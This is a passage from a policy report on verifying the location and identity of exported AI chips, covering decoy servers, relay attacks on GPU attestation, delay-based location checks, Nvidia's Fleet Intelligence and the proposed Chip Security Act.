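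| 6. Send each GPU a fresh challenge | Decoys with no access to the right keys | Relay attacks and extracted keys |
| 7. Test each GPU's performance | Weak GPUs, and small computers holding stolen keys | A different GPU that is just as fast |
| 8. Reach a verdict | Results that contradict each other | Anything that got past all the other steps |

### Before the owner can prepare

With enough warning, an owner can bring genuine servers back for an inspection. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, IAEA nuclear inspectors used to give 24 hours' notice for access, but countries that have signed a stronger agreement accept two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours is too short to fetch 50 servers from abroad, but may be enough to fetch them from a warehouse across town.

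Inspectors therefore need to stop all movement when they arrive. In some START inspections, they could stand at a site's exits and examine whatever left. In a data centre, they should also watch the doors between rooms, so that staff can't wheel the same genuine server from room to room ahead of them.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company provide an inventory, a plan of the racks, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. They want the names because one of the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Requesting these documents just before a visit would reveal that inspectors were coming, so owners should have to keep them up to date at all times.

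For the count, inspectors need a current list of the chips at the site. Government export records show everything a buyer has received over the years, not what is at the site today. Even without a list, inspectors can notice if the building is too small to hold the chips its owner claims to have there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a site's power use with what its chips should need, mainly to find undeclared chips. This would not expose the 50 decoys, because they would lower the site's power use by about 5 per cent at most, and a week of lighter chip use could do the same.

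### How many servers to check

A sample drawn from the registry can expose missing chips but not unlisted ones, so Baker would also have inspectors pick machines in the server room and look them up in the registry. An owner who can't produce a chip may say that it was shipped out yesterday, so Baker suggests a minimum time that sites must keep each chip before shipping it on. Inspectors should draw both samples themselves, on site, after chips have stopped moving.

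The sample size depends on two numbers. Let *f* be the fraction of servers that are decoys, and *d* the probability that one check exposes a decoy. A check on a random server finds a decoy with probability *fd*, so it finds nothing with probability 1 − *fd*. The probability that *n* checks all find nothing is about

(1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For 95 per cent confidence of finding at least one decoy, the probability of finding none must be no more than 0.05. The table gives the number of checks needed.

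| Fraction of decoys | Perfect check (*d* = 1) | Works half the time (*d* = 0.5) | Works one time in ten (*d* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

These figures are for large populations. At a small site the inspector needs fewer checks, because each one rules out a server. If 5 servers out of 100 are decoys, 45 perfect checks are enough.

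If the inspector only reads labels that anyone can move, *d* is close to zero. If *d* is exactly zero, the formula gives a probability of 1 that the inspector finds no decoys, whatever the sample size. An inspector could read the labels on all 1,000 servers and still miss all 50 decoys. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to find a decoy by checking a small sample with a good method than by checking every server with a bad one.

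The formula also assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently, which is often wrong. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the owner has found a trick that beats the check every time. The inspector then has a 50 per cent chance of missing every decoy, even with a sample of thousands. The only protection is to use several different kinds of check. For a similar reason, the eight GPUs in one server count as a single sample if the owner swaps whole servers.

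### From the seal to the power switch

The inspector should examine the seal, the tag and any labels on each selected server before staff touch it, because handling can damage them or give staff an excuse for damage. Staff can then switch the server on while the inspector watches.

This exposes a replica that doesn't work, like those in the Super Micro case. But a decoy with a cheap computer inside will start, spin its fans and display the names of eight GPUs, since software can display any name. The inspector has to ask for something that the computer can't produce by itself.

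### How a decoy borrows a genuine answer

A fresh challenge meets this need only if the decoy can't relay it to the GPU that holds the right key. No other GPU can sign the challenge, but a decoy that can reach that one can forward the challenge and return the signature.

The mathematician John Conway described the trick in 1976 with a story about chess, retold in *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015). A little girl plays two grandmasters by post. She sends each one's moves to the other, so they are really playing each other. She is certain to win one game or draw both, even if she knows nothing about chess.

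A decoy can relay messages between the inspector and the genuine GPU abroad. It sends the inspector's random number over the internet to the genuine GPU, which signs it, and then gives the signed answer to the inspector. The answer passes the check because the number is fresh, the certificate is real and the key is the one in the registry. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the purpose of GPU attestation as proving that a customer's virtual machine is communicating with a genuine, uncompromised GPU. That is still true in a relay attack, even though the GPU is in another country.

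Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, analysed this problem for TPMs, the security chips in ordinary computers. When a user asks the TPM to confirm that their computer is safe, malicious software on the computer forwards the request to a TPM in a machine that the attacker owns. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

Parno wrote out the user's reasoning in formal logic and showed that it leads to a contradiction, in which the same computer is both trusted and untrusted. The contradiction comes from assuming that if a computer reports that it contains a particular TPM, it does. The user's only evidence that the TPM is inside is a report from the computer under suspicion.

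Parno saw two ways to replace the assumption. The user could connect to the TPM through a dedicated port that no software can interfere with, or someone the user trusts could vouch that a particular key belongs to the computer, for example by printing a hash of the key on the case. Parno thought the port was more secure but the printed hash was more likely to be adopted.

A registry is more useful to an inspector than a printed hash because it lists the keys that should be in each server, so a decoy can't use an answer from just any genuine GPU. But the owner still has the listed GPUs and can forward the challenges to them. Unlike Parno's user, who can vouch for the computer's hardware and suspects only its software, the inspector has to suspect the hardware too, because an owner who builds decoys can wire a dedicated port to a hidden transmitter.

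Newer software defences don't solve the inspector's problem either. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who combines a genuine report from one machine with a respected organisation's certificates from another. *PRA-TLS* (2026) guards against this with two protected programs that derive the same secret key only if they run on the same machine. One program encrypts the challenge and the other decrypts it, so the check fails if they are on different machines. This is useful to a customer connecting to a remote service, but a decoy could forward the whole exchange to a single genuine server, where the two keys would match.

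### Isolating the server and timing its replies

The obvious remedy is to cut the decoy off from the genuine GPU. The inspector could have staff disconnect the server's network cables and move the server into a shielded enclosure that blocks radio signals. The power supply needs a filter too, because data can travel along a power cable.

Parno warned that isolation doesn't fully solve the problem, since an attacker who has extracted a key can store it in the decoy. The attack Parno studied would require only one key, from any TPM. To get 50 isolated servers past a registry of keys, the owner would need to extract 400 particular keys, one for each missing GPU. Isolation therefore makes an otherwise cheap attack very expensive, although a government might still pay for it.

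Timing is another possible defence. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) explains distance bounding, a method that Brands and Chaum introduced in the 1990s to stop relay attacks on systems such as payment cards and car keys. The checker sends a series of challenges and times the replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, the responding device can be no farther away than

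distance = speed of light × (total time − time needed to compute the reply) / 2

A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres, and one millisecond changes it by 150 kilometres. Digital signatures are too slow and irregular for timing this precise. When Parno wrote, a TPM took half a second or more to sign. Security chips have become faster since then, but *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) concludes that their signing times still vary too much for protocols that tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds.

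Even perfect timing would show only that the device that replied was within range, not which device it was. The genuine GPU could be in the next room, working for somebody the owner hasn't declared. An inspector standing beside the server would do better to isolate it from other devices.

### Making the GPUs work

A decoy that relays answers does hardly any computation itself, so it may use no more power than a desktop computer. *Attestation Waves* (2021) proposes using power measurements to check what a device is running, partly because attackers can forward ordinary challenges. Its method is meant to work remotely, but an inspector on site can put a meter on the server's power cable. The inspector then runs a demanding task on all eight GPUs, stopping and restarting it at unpredictable moments. A genuine server's power use should rise to around ten kilowatts whenever the task runs and fall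 whenever it stops.

An owner who expects this test could build heaters into the decoy and switch them on and off with the task. The inspector should therefore also look inside the server, and check the task's results and how long the task took.

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, developed a timed test of this kind for Nvidia's A100. They wanted to detect tampering with software on GPUs that have no attestation hardware, but their test also measures what the GPU can do:

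1. The checker sends a fresh random number to each of the GPU's processing blocks.
2. The GPU uses these numbers to calculate a checksum, a short result that depends on every step of a long calculation. The program keeps the GPU at 99 per cent of its maximum speed.
3. The checker times the reply and compares the checksum with its own calculation.

The test took 0.4941 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. They then added a single do-nothing instruction to the program's loop. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, which exceeded the limit, so the test detected the change.

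A weaker GPU would take much longer, and a small computer with a stolen key could not finish in time. A faster GPU could pass by delaying its reply, so the inspector can conclude only that the GPU is at least as fast as an A100. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the checker knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and they tested only the A100. An inspectorate would need a separate version of the test for every other model.

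The test doesn't stop a relay attack by itself. The time limit is 2.3 milliseconds longer than the average run. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so under ideal conditions the extra time is enough for a round trip to a genuine A100 up to 230 kilometres away. A newer, faster GPU could be much farther away and still reply in time.

The test is much stronger on an isolated server, where a decoy needs the extracted keys and eight GPUs as fast as the missing ones to pass both the challenge and the performance test. An owner gains little by removing the original GPUs and leaving eight equally fast ones in their place. The main remaining danger is a decoy containing newer GPUs that the owner wants to hide. The inspector would have to recognise these from their packages or from tests that only the newer GPUs can pass.

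Ivanov and colleagues estimate that a genuine GPU exceeds the limit about 0.5 per cent of the time, so an inspector testing the 472 GPUs in a sample of 59 servers should expect two or three false alarms even if every GPU is genuine. If the inspector repeats each failed test, the chance that at least one genuine GPU in the sample fails twice is about 1 per cent, provided the failures are random. A GPU that runs slowly because of poor cooling will keep failing, so the inspector should record temperatures and clock speeds.

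The checker's own calculation is slow. It took 22 seconds per test on one server processor and 102 seconds on another. But inspectors choose the random numbers, so they should be able to calculate the answers before the visit, as long as they keep the numbers and answers secret until the test.

### Trusting the inspector's equipment

An owner who can swap or reprogram the inspector's computer, power meter or tag reader doesn't need convincing decoys. Inspectors should bring their own equipment and never leave it where the owner could get to it, including in customs or a hotel room.

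But the owner has reason to distrust that equipment, because a computer connected to an AI server could copy a valuable model or plant malicious software. The same conflict arises in nuclear inspections. According to Baker, the country under inspection typically checks the inspectors' equipment and provides some of it, while inspectors can use calibration standards to test it for sabotage. The IAEA also seals its own instruments and authenticates their data.

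For chip inspections, the calibration standards could be a genuine GPU and a decoy, both from the inspectorate's own stock. A reliable reader passes the GPU and fails the decoy. Inspectors should repeat this check during the visit without revealing that a test is under way, because a rigged reader might give correct results whenever it could recognise a test.

Baker and colleagues propose ways for both sides to trust verification devices. All parties would use the same simple, published design, which they might develop jointly. Owners could scan the devices and take apart a random sample. Inspectors could put the devices in tamper-evident enclosures and open some of the enclosures at random.

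Fetter and Garwin's idea of letting the owner dismantle spare tags would also work for portable readers. The inspectors bring ten, and the owner picks one for the inspection and several others to take apart. The owner can't tamper with the chosen reader because the inspectors keep hold of it. Afterwards, the owner could insist that the reader leave the site with only the agreed results in its memory.

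A device that stays at the site between visits is harder to trust. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* raises this objection to a proposal for attaching a small trusted device to a computer, because the method works only if the device remains intact in an untrusted place.

### Writing the verdict

An inspector should compare the results before declaring a server genuine or a decoy. If a server gives eight valid signatures but uses almost no power during the demanding task, it is probably relaying them. If one GPU doesn't answer but the seal is intact and the other seven pass, a fault is more likely than a decoy. The inspector can seal a doubtful server and test it again with another instrument. Inspectors should be able to give a verdict of "unresolved", with a deadline for settling it.

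Avellar and Grunewald want the final report to list the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies and the owner's explanations, with photographs that record the time and place. The report should also state what can be concluded from the sample. If the inspector tests 59 servers with a check that never misses a decoy and finds none, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the servers are decoys. But if ten of the 1,000 servers were decoys, a sample of 59 would miss them all more than half the time.

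Owners may also refuse access to a server. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what the owner was hiding.

### Baker's proposal and the objections to it

Baker's plan for AI chips builds on Shavit's directory. The site's staff would have to give inspectors access to whichever chips they named, and the inspectors would check that each one was present and that nobody had tampered with it. On other visits, inspectors would look for undeclared chips, including in rooms that supposedly contained none.

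Companies and governments may object that inspectors could steal secrets. Baker replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted greater risks when they told each other where their nuclear missiles were and let inspectors visit them. In later inspections under New START, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid the technical details. The comparison is less reassuring about tests than about visits, because connecting a computer to a GPU is very different from looking at a covered warhead. Owners could reduce the risk by removing their data and resetting the GPUs before the test, as long as an inspector watched.

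Baker's cost estimate assumes 2.5 billion AI chips worldwide, far more than existed at the time. If a serious violation required 10,000 to 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. Baker estimates that the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories, and it verifies 25,000 seals.

Baker also estimated downtime, assuming that each check would take 100 chips out of use for a day. The loss came to 0.006 per cent of world output, even on the extreme assumption that AI chips produced all of it. The equivalent figure for nuclear inspections was about 0.002 per cent.

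Baker calls these calculations extremely rough. They also assume perfect checks, and if a check worked only half the time, the number of inspections and the downtime would double. At the example site, taking 59 servers out of use for a day would reduce the year's capacity by only 0.016 per cent. The owner might lose much more if removing one server interrupted a training job that used all the others, so it would need spare servers ready to take over.

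By 2025, Baker and colleagues had extended the plan to cover a chip's whole life. Inspectors would verify the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, possibly using cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. Chips already in use would be harder to include, because inspectors would have to establish their locations and owners retrospectively.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding form of AI auditing, which includes short-notice visits, hardware attestation and destructive tests, is not yet feasible. These ratings are compatible because inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips now, but nobody has yet demonstrated a full set of checks that would reliably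 expose a government's best decoys.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper alternative to some visits, in which officials would choose serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Officials could then test the chips there with their own equipment, which makes a relay attack much harder. The office would need secure storage and trained staff. A chip that arrived on time might still have come from a neighbouring country, and the owner could send in genuine chips while leaving decoys in the racks, so the method can't confirm that a chip was in the right server, only that the owner can produce it quickly.

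## Checking identity and location between inspections

An inspection shows where a chip was on one day, but the owner can move it afterward. Between visits, a regulator can send the chip a challenge over the internet and time the signed reply. The signature identifies the chip, as it would during a visit, and the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the sender.

### How a delay limits distance

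The distance-bounding formula subtracts the computing time from the round-trip time, halves the result and multiplies it by the signal's speed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a server in Singapore challenges a GPU that should be in southern Malaysia. The signed reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, and the regulator knows that the GPU needs 1 millisecond to produce it. The signal therefore travelled for 2 milliseconds, so the GPU is at most 200 kilometres from the server. That rules out mainland China, which is well over 1,000 kilometres away.

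The GPU may be much closer than 200 kilometres, because cable detours and router queues delay messages and make a chip look farther away than it is. An owner can add more delay on purpose, but that only widens the area where the chip might be. To make a GPU in China appear nearby, a smuggler would have to get the reply back sooner than a signal can travel that distance.

The formula's weak point is the computing time, because every millisecond that the regulator can't account for adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty. If the owner in the example found a way to sign instantly, the GPU could be 300 kilometres away and still reply in 3 milliseconds. Signing times vary too much for measuring distances in metres, but an error of a fraction of a millisecond matters little here.

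The figure of 100 kilometres per millisecond also depends on an assumed signal speed. Radio signals and laser signals between satellites travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the figure to 150. A cautious regulator would use the higher figure.

### From one server to a map

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal that builds on 2024 research by Brass and Aarne, describes how a complete system could work:

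1. The operator rents "landmark" servers at known locations, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks time messages to one another, to learn how delay relates to distance on the local networks.
3. The chip connects to one landmark and proves its identity with a certificate from the factory.
4. That landmark gives the chip's address to others nearby. Each one times about 20 replies and keeps the fastest, since congestion can only slow a reply down.
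5. Each landmark converts its fastest time into a distance, which puts the chip somewhere inside a circle. The chip should be where the circles overlap.
6. The operator repeats the measurements over hours or days and investigates only if they keep pointing to the wrong place.

The second step makes the estimate tighter but also easier to attack. Internet traffic rarely takes a straight path, so the landmarks are calibrated to convert a given delay into a shorter distance than the formula allows. The limit is set so that about 95 per cent of their test messages fall within it. An owner with a private, unusually direct cable could beat that limit and make the chip look closer than it is. The proposal describes this attack as expensive and likely to leave traces. A regulator who suspects it can use the formula alone, which gives a larger circle but doesn't depend on the route.

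Published accuracy figures differ, partly because they measure different things. The proposal cites research with a median error below 100 kilometres, including a European test with 80 landmarks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for location checks, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 kilometres). The most optimistic estimate, about 20 miles (32 kilometres) "at best", appears in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Voltgrid News took the figure from a Tech Times article, which credited it to CSET, so it is best treated as a rough guide. Under the formula, an uncertainty of 32 kilometres allows only about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay.

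Each of these figures is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen or to detect that a chip has moved to another data centre in the same city. For sites near a border, the proposal suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals, though the owner would have to install an antenna.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that a network of fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who thinks Nvidia could add the feature through a firmware update without much work.

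### A decoy that answers from the right place

The delay indicates the location of whatever holds the key. This is usually the GPU, but the regulator cannot independently confirm that. The table shows what the regulator would see if the GPU is supposed to be in Singapore.

| What the owner does | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|
| Moves the GPU to Shenzhen and leaves it online | A valid signature that arrives too late |
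| Moves the GPU and leaves a decoy that relays the challenge to it | A valid signature that arrives too late |
| Moves the GPU and leaves a decoy with a copy of its key | A valid signature, on time |
| Moves the GPU and disconnects it | No reply |
| Keeps the GPU in Singapore and rents it to a Chinese company | A valid signature, on time |

Delay checks work well against long-distance relays. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so relaying the challenge over fibre adds at least 26 milliseconds. An owner who can't extract the key therefore loses the easiest way to keep a decoy answering.

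A copied key defeats the check. A small computer holding the key could act as a decoy in the approved building, signing correctly and replying as fast as the GPU would. It could do this for years while the GPU ran somewhere else. The owner would keep the real GPU off the landmarks' network, because the regulator might notice one identity in two places if both devices used the key online.

The server's main processor creates a similar risk. Most GPUs can't run the location protocol, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, so the processor has to run it for them. The processor should pass on only messages that the GPU has signed. If it could sign them itself or reach the GPU over a network, the landmarks would locate the processor rather than the GPU. Newer products that combine processor and GPU limit how far apart the two can be.

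The GPU fingerprint that Tee and Happel proposed would make such a decoy harder to build, but the test takes about 2.9 seconds, which is too long to measure distance well. If an owner can run the test 1 per cent faster than the regulator expects, the owner saves 29 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, that hides about 2,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. The same 1 per cent saving on a 1-millisecond calculation would hide only a kilometre.

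To keep the uncertainty below 100 kilometres, the regulator would have to know the fastest possible time for the fingerprint test to within 1 part in 2,900. That time has to allow for better code, a higher clock speed or a newer GPU, so it is much harder to establish than the average time on 24 rented GPUs. A quick signature locates the key well, and the slow fingerprint test gives some evidence about the hardware, but neither shows that the hardware is at that location, so somebody still has to visit.

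### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a tool that collects some of this evidence. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built optional software that could use a GPU's confidential computing features to indicate which country the GPU was in. Nvidia announced its fleet software as "opt-in" in December 2025, and the service became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

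Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence mainly to help customers run their data centres. According to the company's May blog post, summarised in Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the service displays a customer's GPUs around the world, monitors their health and uses cryptography to verify their integrity. The software is also open source. To judge whether GPUs are where they should be, it uses communication delays and telemetry (data that servers report about their own operation), according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It identifies each GPU from its attestation.

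On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that buy GPUs to rent them out) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool's records feed audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and that Nvidia will continue its own visits to customers' sites. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement gives no starting date or list of the models it covers. Nvidia also hasn't said what will happen to a company that refuses.

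Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, by Nvidia's count, which is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the tool's attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Two of the three models in the Super Micro indictment, the H100 and H200, are older. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the H100 has an identity key and that developers have demonstrated delay-based location on it, so the hardware is not the obstacle. Until Nvidia extends attestation to older models, the tool has weaker evidence of identity for many of the GPUs that smugglers want.

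The new rule also covers only some buyers. A front company that claims to use its GPUs itself isn't a neocloud, and a smuggler's customer in China has no reason to install the software. A missing report can still expose such a GPU, but only if somebody knows it should be reporting. Nvidia would have to compare the GPUs that report with those it has sold, many of which reach buyers through server makers and distributors.

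CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This could be the export-control bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET also wants a bureau-certified third party to run the landmark servers. Fleet Intelligence does not meet this second recommendation, since Nvidia supplies the tool, sells the GPUs and would lose business if a large customer turned out to be a smuggler.

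### What the Chip Security Act would require

Nvidia can drop its own rule at any time, whereas the Chip Security Act would create a legal duty for exporters of advanced AI chips in general. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. Its requirements have since become more flexible and much slower to take effect.

The original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. By July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several ways to comply:

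- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certifications by a company with headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks using signals to a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the Commerce Department approves

A company, not a chip, makes the certifications, which news reports sometimes call "attestations". A company can use this option only if it has continuous, secure control of the chips. That would suit an American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia. Super Micro shouldn't have been able to use this option for the servers it sold to Company-1, because Company-1 controlled them.

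The deadlines come from Rehman, who compared the first version with the one that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026.

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a first security measure | 180 days after the Act becomes law | 1 year |
| Exporters start reporting possible diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger measures | 1 year | 2 years |
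| Commerce requires the stronger measures it finds appropriate | It must | It may, up to 2 years after the assessment |

These are maximum times, so the Commerce Department could act sooner. If Congress passed the March text in December 2026, exporters might not need the first measure until December 2027, and any stronger ones might not come until about the end of 2030. GPUs bought today may be near the end of their useful lives by then.

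The reporting rule may be the most valuable part. If a security measure fails to confirm that a chip is still where it is allowed to be, and the problem isn't fixed within a reasonable time, the exporter would have to tell the Commerce Department. A smuggler could no longer avoid attention by unplugging a GPU. The rule also covers attempts to deceive the check, but a successful attempt, such as using a decoy with a copied key, wouldn't trigger a report because the check would pass.

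The Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that this record-keeping should be compulsory, partly because the records could help verify a later treaty. A more immediate reason to require it is that neither a landmark nor an auditor can detect that a chip is in the wrong place without a record of where it should be.

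In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the plan, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text, which could still change the options and deadlines.

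### The case for the Act and the case against it

Supporters argue that smuggling is common and that the technology exists and costs little compared with the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, wants every chip that leaves the United States "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, so few now dispute the need for better enforcement.

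The industry's main objection is practical. In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new", "untested" and "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him otherwise, and he recalls its representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Newsroom America reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review he hadn't asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

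Foster's account is one supporter's memory of unrecorded conversations, but Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes it more believable. Nvidia can hardly call it infeasible to find out which country a GPU is in when it requires its own customers to use a tool that does so. A better criticism is that the tool is untested against deceptive owners. The more than 100,000 GPUs running Fleet Intelligence show only that cooperative customers can install the software at scale.

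Another objection is that regulators should care about who uses a GPU, not where it is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. The network delay used to check its location would be the same in both cases. This is a real limit, but it is a reason to add rules, such as the Commerce Department's new controls on remote access, because a regulator still needs to find a GPU before learning who is using it.

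Nvidia has also warned against "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety replies that the Act explicitly does not require anything that could hinder a chip's operation, and that data centres with no internet connection can use audits instead. The Act can therefore help officials find a smuggled GPU but won't stop it from working. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the GPU could connect.

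CSET's researchers support location checks but think people have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. They judged five groups of methods by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory software did not meet the security criterion. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks.

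That result supports using delay-based checks for routine monitoring of many chips. It is less useful for deciding how to catch a determined state, because any such model has to assume how often owners can fool each method, and nobody has good data on copied keys. An inspectorate worried about decoys should also visit some sites where every reading looks perfect, since a good decoy produces no suspicious readings.

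Rehman, by contrast, criticises the Act as too weak. It requires only that audits be "periodic", so they could fall in the same week every year, giving a dishonest owner plenty of time to prepare. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants random or very short-notice inspections alongside scheduled ones, as in nuclear verification.

The word doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from requiring surprise visits, and the Act's broader demand for "reliable verification" is a reason to require them. But an auditor could arrive unannounced and only count stickers, because the options in the July draft don't specify what an auditor must do on arrival. The Commerce Department could fix both problems in one regulation by having auditors choose the date and the servers, switch the servers on and challenge the GPUs inside.
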